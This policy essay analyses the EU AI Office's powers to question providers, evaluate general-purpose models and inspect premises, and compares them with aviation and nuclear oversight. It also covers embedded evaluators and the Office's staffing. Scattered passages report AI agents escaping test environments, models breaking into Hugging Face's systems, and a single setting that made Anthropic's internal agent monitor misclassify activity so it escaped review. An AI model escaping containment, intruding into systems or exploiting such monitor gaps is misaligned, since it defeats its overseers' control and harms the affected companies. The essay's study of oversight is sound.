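The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with a provider before sending it a request for information. It may also do so before requesting access to a model, to learn about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Article 101 does not list refusing to take part among the grounds for a fine, but a provider that refuses can probably expect a formal request.

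If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it may ask the AI Office for help. The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### When the Office may evaluate a model

The AI Office may also test a model itself, or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation:

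- to assess whether a provider is complying with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the top class, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The compliance ground covers any general-purpose model, but the Office must first have requested information and found it inadequate. The systemic-risk ground does not require an earlier request. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes this ground as depending on an alert from the panel, but the words "in particular" in the AI Act suggest that an alert is only the most typical reason. If the Office saw a worrying test result in a Model Report, it could probably act without an alert.

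In both cases, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before the evaluation. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal. Article 101 applies the 3% limit to refusing information and to refusing access, although Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Suppose the Office gives a provider four weeks to answer questions about a cyber test, spends two weeks studying the reply and consulting the Board, and then allows two weeks to set up access. Testing would start eight weeks after the first letter, or later if the provider gets an extension. On the systemic-risk ground, the Office could skip the questions and start in about half that time.

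### What access to a model can include

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission elaborated on this phrase in Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

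The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, along with a deadline. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Each type listed in Article 2 helps to answer different questions:

- Through an API, officials can give the model tasks and measure how it performs, much as a customer could.
- Source code can show how the company's software filters requests and whether a safeguard described in the Model Report exists.
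- With the model weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, testers can study its internal calculations or retrain it to see whether its refusals are easy to remove.
- On the hosting infrastructure, they can check that the version they tested is the one that customers use.
- By inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction, they can see hidden instructions or change part of the model's working and observe the effect.

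Article 2 also mentions "internal access" without defining it. Access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees, and is not limited to those levels. This matters because developers often keep versions of a model that lack its training to refuse dangerous requests, and use them to measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. An official who could test only the public version might record a refusal and learn nothing about what the model can do.

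The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (how much work the system can handle at once). These can determine whether an evaluation is possible. In the earlier example, 50 hacking challenges were too few to show whether a model was below the 50% threshold. If the Office ran 500 comparable challenges and the model again solved 44%, the confidence interval would narrow to about 40–48%, entirely below the threshold. At two hours per challenge, this would take almost six weeks if the provider allowed one session at a time, but 20 hours with 50 sessions in parallel.

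Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A provider could not satisfy the decision by giving evaluators an account limited to a few questions an hour.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track or record its access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the Office's test questions might train its next model on them, or adjust its safeguards to block those questions and little else. Switching off logs does not rule out special treatment of the evaluators, because the provider still knows that an evaluation is taking place. Volkswagen, for example, installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. The Office would also need access to the hosting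 infrastructure to compare the model it is testing with the one that serves the public.

### Whether officials may enter premises or question staff

The AI Office may now enter business premises and question staff, but only when it supervises certain AI systems, not when it enforces the duties on general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary from a civil society project, lists on-site inspections among the Office's new investigatory powers, and readers might assume that these inspections cover models too.

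The Omnibus added Article 75a to the AI Act. Under this article, officials inspecting a company may enter its premises in the EU, examine and copy records, ask staff for oral explanations, record the answers, and seal rooms or files. Article 75a refers to the general powers of market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety in the EU. These powers include "unannounced on-site inspections" under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019).

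The AI Office can inspect a company without first opening a formal investigation, but it must inform the member state's authority beforehand. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive and may ask why the Office suspects a breach. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the Office, calling in the police if appropriate.

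All of these powers serve the tasks in Article 75(1), which concern two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and regulated products. The second is systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines.

The rules for supervising model providers are in a different part of the Act, Articles 88 to 94. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the articles' titles, which cover enforcement, monitoring, alerts, information, evaluations, measures and procedural rights. None of the titles refers to an inspection power. The Omnibus did not amend these articles, and its recitals, which explain its purpose, treat the Commission's existing powers over models separately from the new ones over systems.

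The difference between a model and a system can be slight in practice. A chatbot is an AI system, while the trained network that produces its answers is a general-purpose model, and the same company often makes both. The Office could seek to enter such a company's premises in the EU to check how its chatbot labels synthetic images, but not to check whether the company had run its tests for biological weapons risk on the underlying model. This distinction is hard to justify on safety grounds, but it follows from lawmakers' decision to give the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which deals with products and systems.

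Officials inspecting a chatbot might find evidence about the underlying model. The Office could probably use that evidence, because Article 75a limits the use of collected information to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the regulation, the AI Act, includes the duties on models. Its legal position would be weaker if it inspected the chatbot mainly to investigate the model, because it must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection.

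Evaluators might also visit a developer's offices to test a model under Article 92, for instance if the Commission and the provider agreed that the weights should stay in a secure room there. The power covers technical means of access, so it does not let evaluators walk through the building or require an engineer to explain why a test was late.

### The two regimes compared

The main rights of access compare as follows:

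| Object of access | Who may demand it | Trigger | Notice | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airline's records | Aviation authority | None needed | None required | Possible suspension of the certificate |
| A model provider's documents and information | AI Office | Information needed to assess compliance | Written request with a deadline | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
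| An airline's premises, with questions to staff | Aviation authority | None needed | None required | Limits on operations, or suspension or loss of the certificate |
| A model provider's premises and staff, to check duties on models | Nobody at the AI Office | No power | No power | None |
| A company's premises and staff, to check AI systems under Article 75(1) | AI Office | Needed for its supervisory tasks | None required for the company, but the national authority must know first and a judge may have to agree | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, plus daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover |
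| An aircraft, including the cockpit in flight | Aviation authority | An inspection | The inspector shows a credential | Possible suspension of the certificate |
| A general-purpose model | AI Office | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | Consultation of the AI Board, then a decision with a deadline | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The AI Office is better placed than an aviation authority to examine the product. An inspector in a jump seat sees one crew on one flight and can't ask them to fly into a storm. The Office could run a model through thousands of dangerous situations in a controlled environment and repeat the same test on the same version a month later. It could also retrain the model, remove its safeguards and look at its internal calculations.

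The AI Office's ability to examine the company is much weaker. It can demand a dated log showing that staff ran a cyber test, but it can't arrive on the day of the test and watch. It could ask to interview employees, but the company could refuse or choose whom to send. These limits matter most when the Office needs to judge whether a procedure is operating and effective, not just present and suitable.

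The Office also has no power to inspect physical security at data centres, although Article 55 requires providers to protect the model's physical infrastructure. The Office has to rely on documents, outside security reviews and whatever the provider agrees to show.

Extending Article 75a to models would require a fairly short amendment to the AI Act, since the procedure and court safeguards already exist. The power would still apply only within the EU. That would be enough for much of Mistral AI's work in Paris, but most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States. Aviation authorities deal with this problem by making access a condition of certification. The AI Office does not issue certificates, but a revised Code could include a commitment to accept visits, which a signatory could agree to extend to offices outside the EU.

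### Models before release and inside the company

Aviation authorities get access to an aircraft long before it carries passengers. Even a prototype needs special permission to fly, and under 14 CFR 21.33, an applicant for design approval must let the FAA carry out any inspection or flight test necessary to determine compliance.

The European Commission explains that the duty to notify can apply during development, so the AI Office may also hear about a model early. But it is doubtful that the Office can demand access at that point. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market and exempts much research and development before then, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model falls outside Article 92.

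The Commission could point out that a company with other models on the market is already a provider, and that the duty to notify would achieve little if officials then had to wait. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including preventing a model from being made available on the market, which seems to imply that it can sometimes act before a release. However, it would need initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. An implementing regulation also cannot extend the scope of the Act. The developer's reading of the scope seems stronger, at least for a model that is still in testing.

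Models that a company never releases are harder still for the Commission to access. According to recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could use a powerful model to write its code for a year without placing the model on the market. If that model also helped build a product sold in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model's use was essential and therefore not exempt, but the argument is untested.

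An internal model can still cause harm outside the company, for example if an AI agent escapes from its test environment, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 91 lets the Office ask about an unreleased model where the answer is necessary to assess the provider's compliance on a released one. The Office might ask whether both models run on the same servers, since a failure to contain one could expose the other. But the answers are a poor substitute for testing the internal model.

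### Security and trade secrets

After the Commission published a draft implementing regulation in March 2026, the law firm briefing *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (CMS, 2026) advised providers to prepare early because these access powers are so broad.

The most serious objection is that a model could be stolen. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas an aviation inspector can watch a flight without copying the aircraft. If evaluators moved the weights to their own computers, thieves would have another place to attack, perhaps with weaker protection than the developer's.

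The implementing regulation partly addresses this concern. Because access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, the Commission should not demand weights for a test that works equally well through an API. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements. The expert must maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment, and the Commission may end the appointment if that security proves inadequate. The AI Act also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it and delete it when they no longer need it.

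None of these rules specifies security strong enough to withstand a determined state-backed thief. The weights would usually be safer if they stayed in the provider's own protected environment and evaluators worked there. The Commission can set this as a condition in its decision, but the regulation does not require it to.

If someone stole a model during an evaluation, switching off logs could also remove evidence of who did it. Article 2 lets the Commission disable logging only as far as necessary, so the provider could still record who connected and how much data left the system, but not the test questions or answers. If even those records would reveal too much, the Commission could hold the logs itself and open them after a suspected theft.

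Developers also worry that rivals will learn their methods. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must not disclose business secrets in documents it obtained for those proceedings, with certain exceptions. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from competitors. Normally, only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full documents, and they must not pass the contents to their client. If the Commission wants to disclose something that a company considers secret, it must give the company at least a week to object. The Commission can still disclose the information if it decides that the information is not secret or that there is an overriding interest in releasing it.

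A company must mark and justify its claims of secrecy within the Commission's deadline, or the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. These rules seem adequate for ordinary trade secrets such as training methods, because a court can compensate a company after a leak. They seem much less adequate for model weights, because nobody can recover every copy once they are stolen.

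## Inspectors assigned to one company and proposals for resident AI regulators

Inspectors can make better use of their legal access when they know where to look, so the FAA assigns them to oversee a particular airline, often for years. The AI Office has not published a similar arrangement for AI developers, but several researchers and policy writers want to put regulators or independent evaluators inside these companies. A few evaluators have already worked inside them.

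### Principal inspectors and their teams

The FAA assigns three principal inspectors to a large American airline. One covers operations, including pilots, training and flight dispatch, another covers the maintenance of airframes and engines, and the third covers avionics, the aircraft's electronics and instruments. *POI (Principal Operations Inspector)*, a glossary entry from the software company Aviatize, describes the operations inspector as the FAA's main contact for the airline. Small operators have assigned inspectors too. One FAA vacancy for a principal maintenance inspector names the charter company Elite Air as the operator the inspector will oversee.

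The principal inspectors assigned to a large airline lead a team. According to an FAA vacancy notice, *Aviation Safety Inspector, Assistant Principal Maintenance Inspector*, the maintenance assistant checks that the company has enough staff and equipment, trains people properly and keeps adequate records. The assistant also chairs meetings with the company and can refuse or withdraw an approval if the company does not correct a problem. The operations assistant helps plan the year's inspections, according to the FAA's *The Assistant Principal Operations Inspector (APOI)*.

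Other inspectors specialise further. A notice on the job board Disability Talent describes an inspector who regularly visits the airline's stations and reports any problems to the principal inspector. DOM Magazine, an aviation maintenance publication, lists posts for cabin safety and for managing the programme through which an airline's employees voluntarily report safety problems.

Suppose such a team oversees an airline with 80 aircraft. In January, the principal inspectors go through last year's findings and see that the airline has moved its heavy maintenance to a new contractor. They plan extra visits there and postpone the review of a procedure that has worked well for years. In February, two inspectors spend a night shift at the contractor's hangar, comparing the paperwork with the aircraft.

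In April, the airline applies to add a new aircraft type, so the operations inspector's team reviews the training programme and watches some simulator sessions. During the summer, inspectors ride in cockpits and examine aircraft at the gate. In September, the airline reports that it has missed an inspection on two aircraft. The maintenance inspector must find out whether the airline has stopped flying them and whether its proposed correction addresses the cause. Between these events, the team probably spends much of its time on manual revisions and meetings.

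An inspector who has read an airline's manuals for four years will notice when a revision removes a second signature from a maintenance check. An inspector who visits the hangar every month may see that experienced mechanics are leaving, long before their departure affects any safety statistic. Employees also know which inspector to call. If the airline misses a deadline for correcting a problem, a particular official has to explain why the FAA allowed it.

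Inspectors' familiarity with a company has to inform the regulator's decisions, though. Some FAA inspectors knew about Boeing's recurring trouble with part removals, but the agency made little use of that knowledge when planning audits.

### The missed inspections at Southwest Airlines

The best-known failure of this arrangement involved Southwest Airlines. In 2004, the FAA ordered airlines to inspect certain Boeing 737s repeatedly for fatigue cracks in the fuselage. Southwest missed some of these inspections on 46 aircraft, which it flew on 59,791 flights between June 2006 and March 2007.

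Southwest discovered the lapse and told the FAA on 15 March 2007. An airline could avoid a penalty under the agency's voluntary disclosure programme by reporting its own violation, provided it stopped the violation immediately. The principal maintenance inspector accepted Southwest's disclosure, but the airline kept flying the aircraft, which made another 1,451 flights by 23 March. When Southwest inspected all 46 aircraft, it found cracks in six.

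Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, brought the case to Congress. Boutris had worried about Southwest's compliance with such orders since 2003 and had asked for a formal investigation, but the principal maintenance inspector resisted. After an anonymous complaint against Boutris, the FAA took him off the Southwest work for several months. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had worked in the office that oversaw the airline.

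The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in March 2008, almost a year after the disclosure, and the House transportation committee held a hearing the next month. Southwest said passengers had not been in danger and cited Boeing's support. It settled for $7.5 million in 2009, or about $122 for each of the 61,242 flights.

The US Transportation Department's Inspector General concluded in 2008 that the FAA office overseeing Southwest Airlines had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline. The office had also not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety orders since 1999, so its inspectors had not used their access to check the most relevant process.

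After the case, the FAA required more senior officials, at both the airline and the agency, to approve voluntary disclosures. It also gave inspectors a way to report concerns above their own office. Since 2011, airlines have been barred from using a former inspector to represent them before the FAA if that person was responsible for overseeing them in the previous two years. In 2012, Congress created an office to investigate safety complaints from FAA employees. The Inspector General also recommended rotating supervisory inspectors between airlines, but the FAA did not adopt this, partly because of the cost.

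The Inspector General published another report on Southwest in February 2020. The airline had bought 88 used aircraft from foreign carriers and put them into service without confirming that they met US requirements. These aircraft had carried 17.2 million passengers on more than 150,000 flights. Southwest had also frequently given its pilots incorrect weight and balance data. The FAA had accepted the airline's argument that these problems posed a low risk, and FAA inspectors were not evaluating Southwest's risk assessments or safety culture as part of their oversight of its SMS.

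Different people made these later decisions, under rules that the FAA had tightened after 2008. This suggests that replacing a compromised inspector is not enough. Inspectors who talk to one airline every day can come to accept its way of judging risk, even if none of them is looking for a job there.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further than the FAA by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two to a site. The plant's owner must give them their own offices there free of charge. They walk through the plant, watch maintenance and attend meetings, and they can be in the control room within minutes if something goes wrong.

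Once resident inspectors have met security and radiation protection requirements, federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The plant must also make sure that its staff do not warn each other when an inspector arrives, unless the inspector asks them to. With a warning, staff could start following procedures before the inspector reached them.

The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site. The inspector then moves to another plant or a different job, which usually means moving house. The NRC loses some knowledge of the plant each time, but it avoids leaving one person to decide for 20 years what counts as normal there. Specialists from regional offices also inspect the plants, so the agency does not rely on the residents' judgement alone.

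Inspectors based at a site can still miss a hazard there. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC resident inspectors had been working at the plant while the corrosion developed over several years and left visible deposits.

### Proposals to put supervisors inside AI developers

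Some proposals would give this work to public officials and model it on bank supervision. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes supervisors who could review internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, evaluate new products before release and require changes when they saw a worrying pattern.

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on this idea and on a 2025 paper by Peter Wills. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important bank holding companies. These teams mainly assess how a bank manages its risks and leave responsibility for the risks with the bank, much as the FAA does with an SMS. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer looks misleading.

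The essay treats an office on the company's premises as optional. One American bank regulator stations staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators mostly do not, because supervisors can read a bank's records from anywhere. According to the essay, AI supervision is likely to resemble bank supervision in this respect, except that supervisors should examine a model's internal workings at the developer's offices for security.

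Physical presence probably matters somewhat more than the essay suggests. A supervisor in Brussels can read a log of a dangerous-capability test, but is less likely to hear an engineer mention over lunch that the team ran the test twice and kept the better result. Even so, the main benefit comes from having the same people follow the same company, which the AI Office could arrange without basing staff in San Francisco.

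In *Send Them In*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht says he would rather station independent evaluators than government officials inside AI developers. Leicht imagines the evaluators reading a developer's internal messages, sitting in its cafeteria and asking to speak to executives. They would investigate incidents and have a direct line to the US government to warn it about dangerous decisions, but only the government could order the company to act. Leicht argues that the government lacks the expertise to do the work itself, that developers' staff would stop talking if officials joined the conversation, and that placing officials inside private companies is too intrusive.

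Other writers want private bodies to do more of the oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for audits by for-profit and non-profit organizations, so that the public does not have to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or entirely on governments' technical capacity. Under a related proposal, governments would license private verifiers that compete to certify developers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes this proposal, and the Southwest case supports its concern. The FAA's inspectors were too accommodating even though Southwest did not choose or pay them. A verifier that could lose its largest client to a more lenient competitor would have a stronger reason to overlook a problem.

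### The first embedded evaluators

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models remotely, often before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators access similar to what employees in comparable roles have to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They would usually work in the developer's offices. They would examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body.

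The strongest evidence for the idea comes from a pilot in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be reviewed. METR considered the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the model remotely would have been very unlikely to find it, because the flaw was in the monitoring system.

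METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. On-site access is therefore of limited use if the company controls what investigators can examine.

In September 2026, the heads of several developers endorsed embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and practitioners then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, several evaluation organisations at each company, and protection from retaliation. They also said evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

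Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, which will publish its results. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's role fits the Forum's conditions poorly because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

The four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have narrower access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine efforts to align or control them.

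The terms of another pilot show how much a developer can control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it considers its access "not comparable" to an employee's. But it accepts no payment, may report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

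NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

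The rule on conversations is the most worrying of these terms. A nuclear plant is not allowed to announce that an inspector has arrived, whereas an OpenAI employee with a concern may have to raise it with the company's knowledge. That would probably deter the employees with the most to tell an evaluator more than anyone else.

### What the AI Office means by "embedded evaluation"

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines the term as an approach in which qualified, independent external evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documentation to assess systemic risks over an extended period.

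The definition does not require evaluators to work on the provider's premises. The Commission cites the letter in which the Forum asks for access to the same physical spaces as senior staff. It also cites the paper by Charnock and colleagues, who mainly discuss on-site work but accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely. On-site placement therefore seems to be one option for the workshop to discuss.

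The call asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade evaluators. The Office would then supervise the evaluators embedded in the company, but the Commission does not propose to give its own officials that embedded role. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), for an earlier workshop planned for July, sought advice on the independence and qualifications of the external evaluators that the Code requires. The January workshop may also cover how long assessments should last, when a provider may redact a report, and whether evaluators need rotation and cooling-off periods.

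A good standard for embedded evaluators would help the Office even if it never embedded its own staff. The Office could compare an evaluator's report with the company's Model Report and ask about any differences. It could also request the unredacted version from the provider if it needed that to assess compliance. But the evaluators would still choose their questions under an agreement with the company, and the Office would need officials who understood the answers.

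### Capture, security, cost and jurisdiction

Regulatory capture, in which officials start to serve the companies they oversee, can happen through job offers or daily contact. Capture through daily contact may be especially hard to prevent in AI, because many evaluators and developers' safety staff share training, friends and a sense of mission. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists remedies that Wills collected from other industries, including rotation at least every five years, a cooling-off period of several years, and an official who has to argue the opposite case. Wills also recommends examining one issue across several companies. This would let the AI Office notice, for example, if a developer's supposedly normal delay in running cyber tests was twice as long as anyone else's.

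Leicht expects capture to become less of a problem once governments mandate the evaluations, because developers could no longer revoke evaluators' access. That would remove one source of pressure on evaluators, but FAA oversight of Southwest was also mandatory.

Security is a reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access, but not necessarily about having them on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who use company-managed devices in a supervised room pose less risk of theft than those who connect over the internet. Evaluators on site may overhear trade secrets, but a cooling-off period would restrict their moves to competitors, while an ordinary employee may be free to join one immediately.

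The number of staff needed depends mainly on how many companies are covered. According to the essay on continuous supervision, three to six American developers are at the frontier. Supervising them with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 45 to 120 people, not counting staff for European or Chinese companies.

Jurisdiction is the hardest problem for the EU. The AI Office has no right to enter a developer's offices to check whether it is meeting its duties on models, so an official could stay at an American developer only as long as the company allowed it. The US government might also object to foreign officials seeing as much as employees do of technology that it considers strategic. Leicht finds even American officials too intrusive, and many people in Washington would presumably object more strongly to European ones.

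### An assignment for one provider

The AI Office could still assign named people to each provider with systemic-risk models, base them in Brussels and arrange regular visits. For a leading American developer, the core team might look like this:

| Role | Main work | Time with this provider |
|---|---|---|
| Lead officer | Acts as the main contact, follows changes to the Framework and tracks corrections | Three years |
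| Technical deputy | Studies Model Reports, repeats selected tests and talks to the engineers | Three years, starting 18 months after the lead |
| Second reviewer | Works mainly on another provider and reviews important decisions from the written record | One year |

Staggering the start dates would ensure that one of the two people who deal with the company every week always has at least 18 months' experience of it. A three-year term is much shorter than a nuclear resident's, but a frontier developer's models and methods change far more in three years than a power plant does. The Office would lose some expertise with each move, although a former lead could use much of it at another provider.

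With the company's agreement, the lead and the deputy could spend a week at the developer's offices four times a year. They would follow one commitment in the developer's Framework from the written procedure to the people who carry it out, and choose which employees to interview. They could schedule one visit during the tests before a major release. If the company refused a visit or insisted on sending a lawyer to every interview, they would record that and rely more on formal requests.

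The second reviewer would not attend these meetings or socialise with the company's staff. The lead could open an inquiry alone, but would need the reviewer's signature to close one, extend a deadline or accept that a problem posed little risk. The deputy could take a disagreement to the reviewer without the lead's permission. EU staff rules already require officials to declare jobs they take within two years of leaving, and allow the Commission to forbid those that conflict with its interests. The Office could announce that it would normally object to a team member joining the provider.

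Suppose the developer tells the lead that its identity checks have failed for 300 customers with access to advanced hacking abilities. It promises a repair within ten days and asks the Office to treat the matter as closed. The lead has worked with the developer's engineers for two years, trusts them and is inclined to agree. The reviewer, who has never met them, asks whether the 300 customers still have access. If they do, the reviewer refuses to sign until the developer suspends their access.

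## Technical staffing and funding of the regulator

If the AI Office supervised 15 providers and gave each a full-time lead officer and technical deputy, it would need 30 people for those posts. Its AI safety unit, which works on the most advanced models, has about 40 people. Aviation authorities have far more staff and still run short of inspectors. They also rely on experts they do not employ, and this reliance contributed to the failures in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX.

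### Inspectors in aviation

The FAA employs roughly 4,000 aviation safety inspectors, and the office that oversees one of the largest American airlines typically has several dozen. EASA has about 800 staff, but most of the inspectors who oversee European airlines work for national authorities.

The FAA mostly recruits people who have done the work they will inspect. An operations inspector for airlines normally needs at least 1,500 flying hours and an airline transport pilot certificate, the licence an airline captain must hold. A maintenance inspector needs a mechanic's certificate and experience with large aircraft. Recruits train at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, then work under an experienced inspector before inspecting alone.

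The US Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in early 2026 that understaffing and high turnover had weakened the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines. Inspectors had sometimes inspected by video when they should have gone in person. An understaffed regulator tends to cut site visits first, although they are often the best way to learn whether a procedure is operating.

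The EU's air operations regulation requires each aviation authority to have enough qualified staff for its tasks and a system for planning their availability. The AI Act requires member states to give their national authorities adequate resources, but it sets no comparable staffing rule for the AI Office.

### How many people the AI Office has

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures come from Henna Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

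In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The latest count, about 40, comes from a New York Times article of 27 September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The safety unit therefore seems to have grown little, if at all, in the months when the Office gained its enforcement powers.

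The Office as a whole has grown more slowly than planned. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, only around 30 of whom were implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, so judging by the mid-2026 figure, the Office seems to have missed its target or lost staff in the meantime.

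*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a testing scheme for AI systems. In July 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people by September. The new staff had either not started by then or gone to other units, which also have to enforce the rules on chatbots, deepfakes and prohibited practices.

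The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applications that closed in September, estimates about 40 further enforcement posts during 2027. The posts depend on the EU's budget negotiations, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. These staff do necessary work, such as noticing when a provider misses a deadline, but they can't judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good.

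### Why recruitment is difficult

In 2025, Transformer found that the Office's job postings offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment until mid-2026.

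AI Office staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the people who have worked on frontier models in California. The office also faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many in it move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

Aviation inspectors can spend a whole career in the job, but the AI Office contracts on offer for 2027 last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. The Office could not be sure of keeping a new recruit assigned to one provider for three years, and after six it would lose even an excellent recruit unless that person found another kind of post.

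The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has recruited much faster than the AI Office. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It pays more than normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, although the two sums may cover different periods. At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025.

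Torchio and Goodger (2025) cite the institute's 250 staff in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* to argue that the AI Office should recruit more technical experts. The comparison is fair for testing capacity, but the institute mainly does research and tests models, and it does not enforce any law. The AI Office also needs people who can question an engineer about a missing log and build a case that holds up in court, so it probably needs more staff than the institute to do the same amount of testing.

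### Targets and workload

In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the AI Act. They took these figures from an earlier proposal by a group of AI experts. They said the Office's existing staff were exceptional but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They wanted a separate foresight unit to do this. They also thought that more staff alone would not be enough, and urged the Commission to copy the British institute's headhunting, higher pay and faster hiring.

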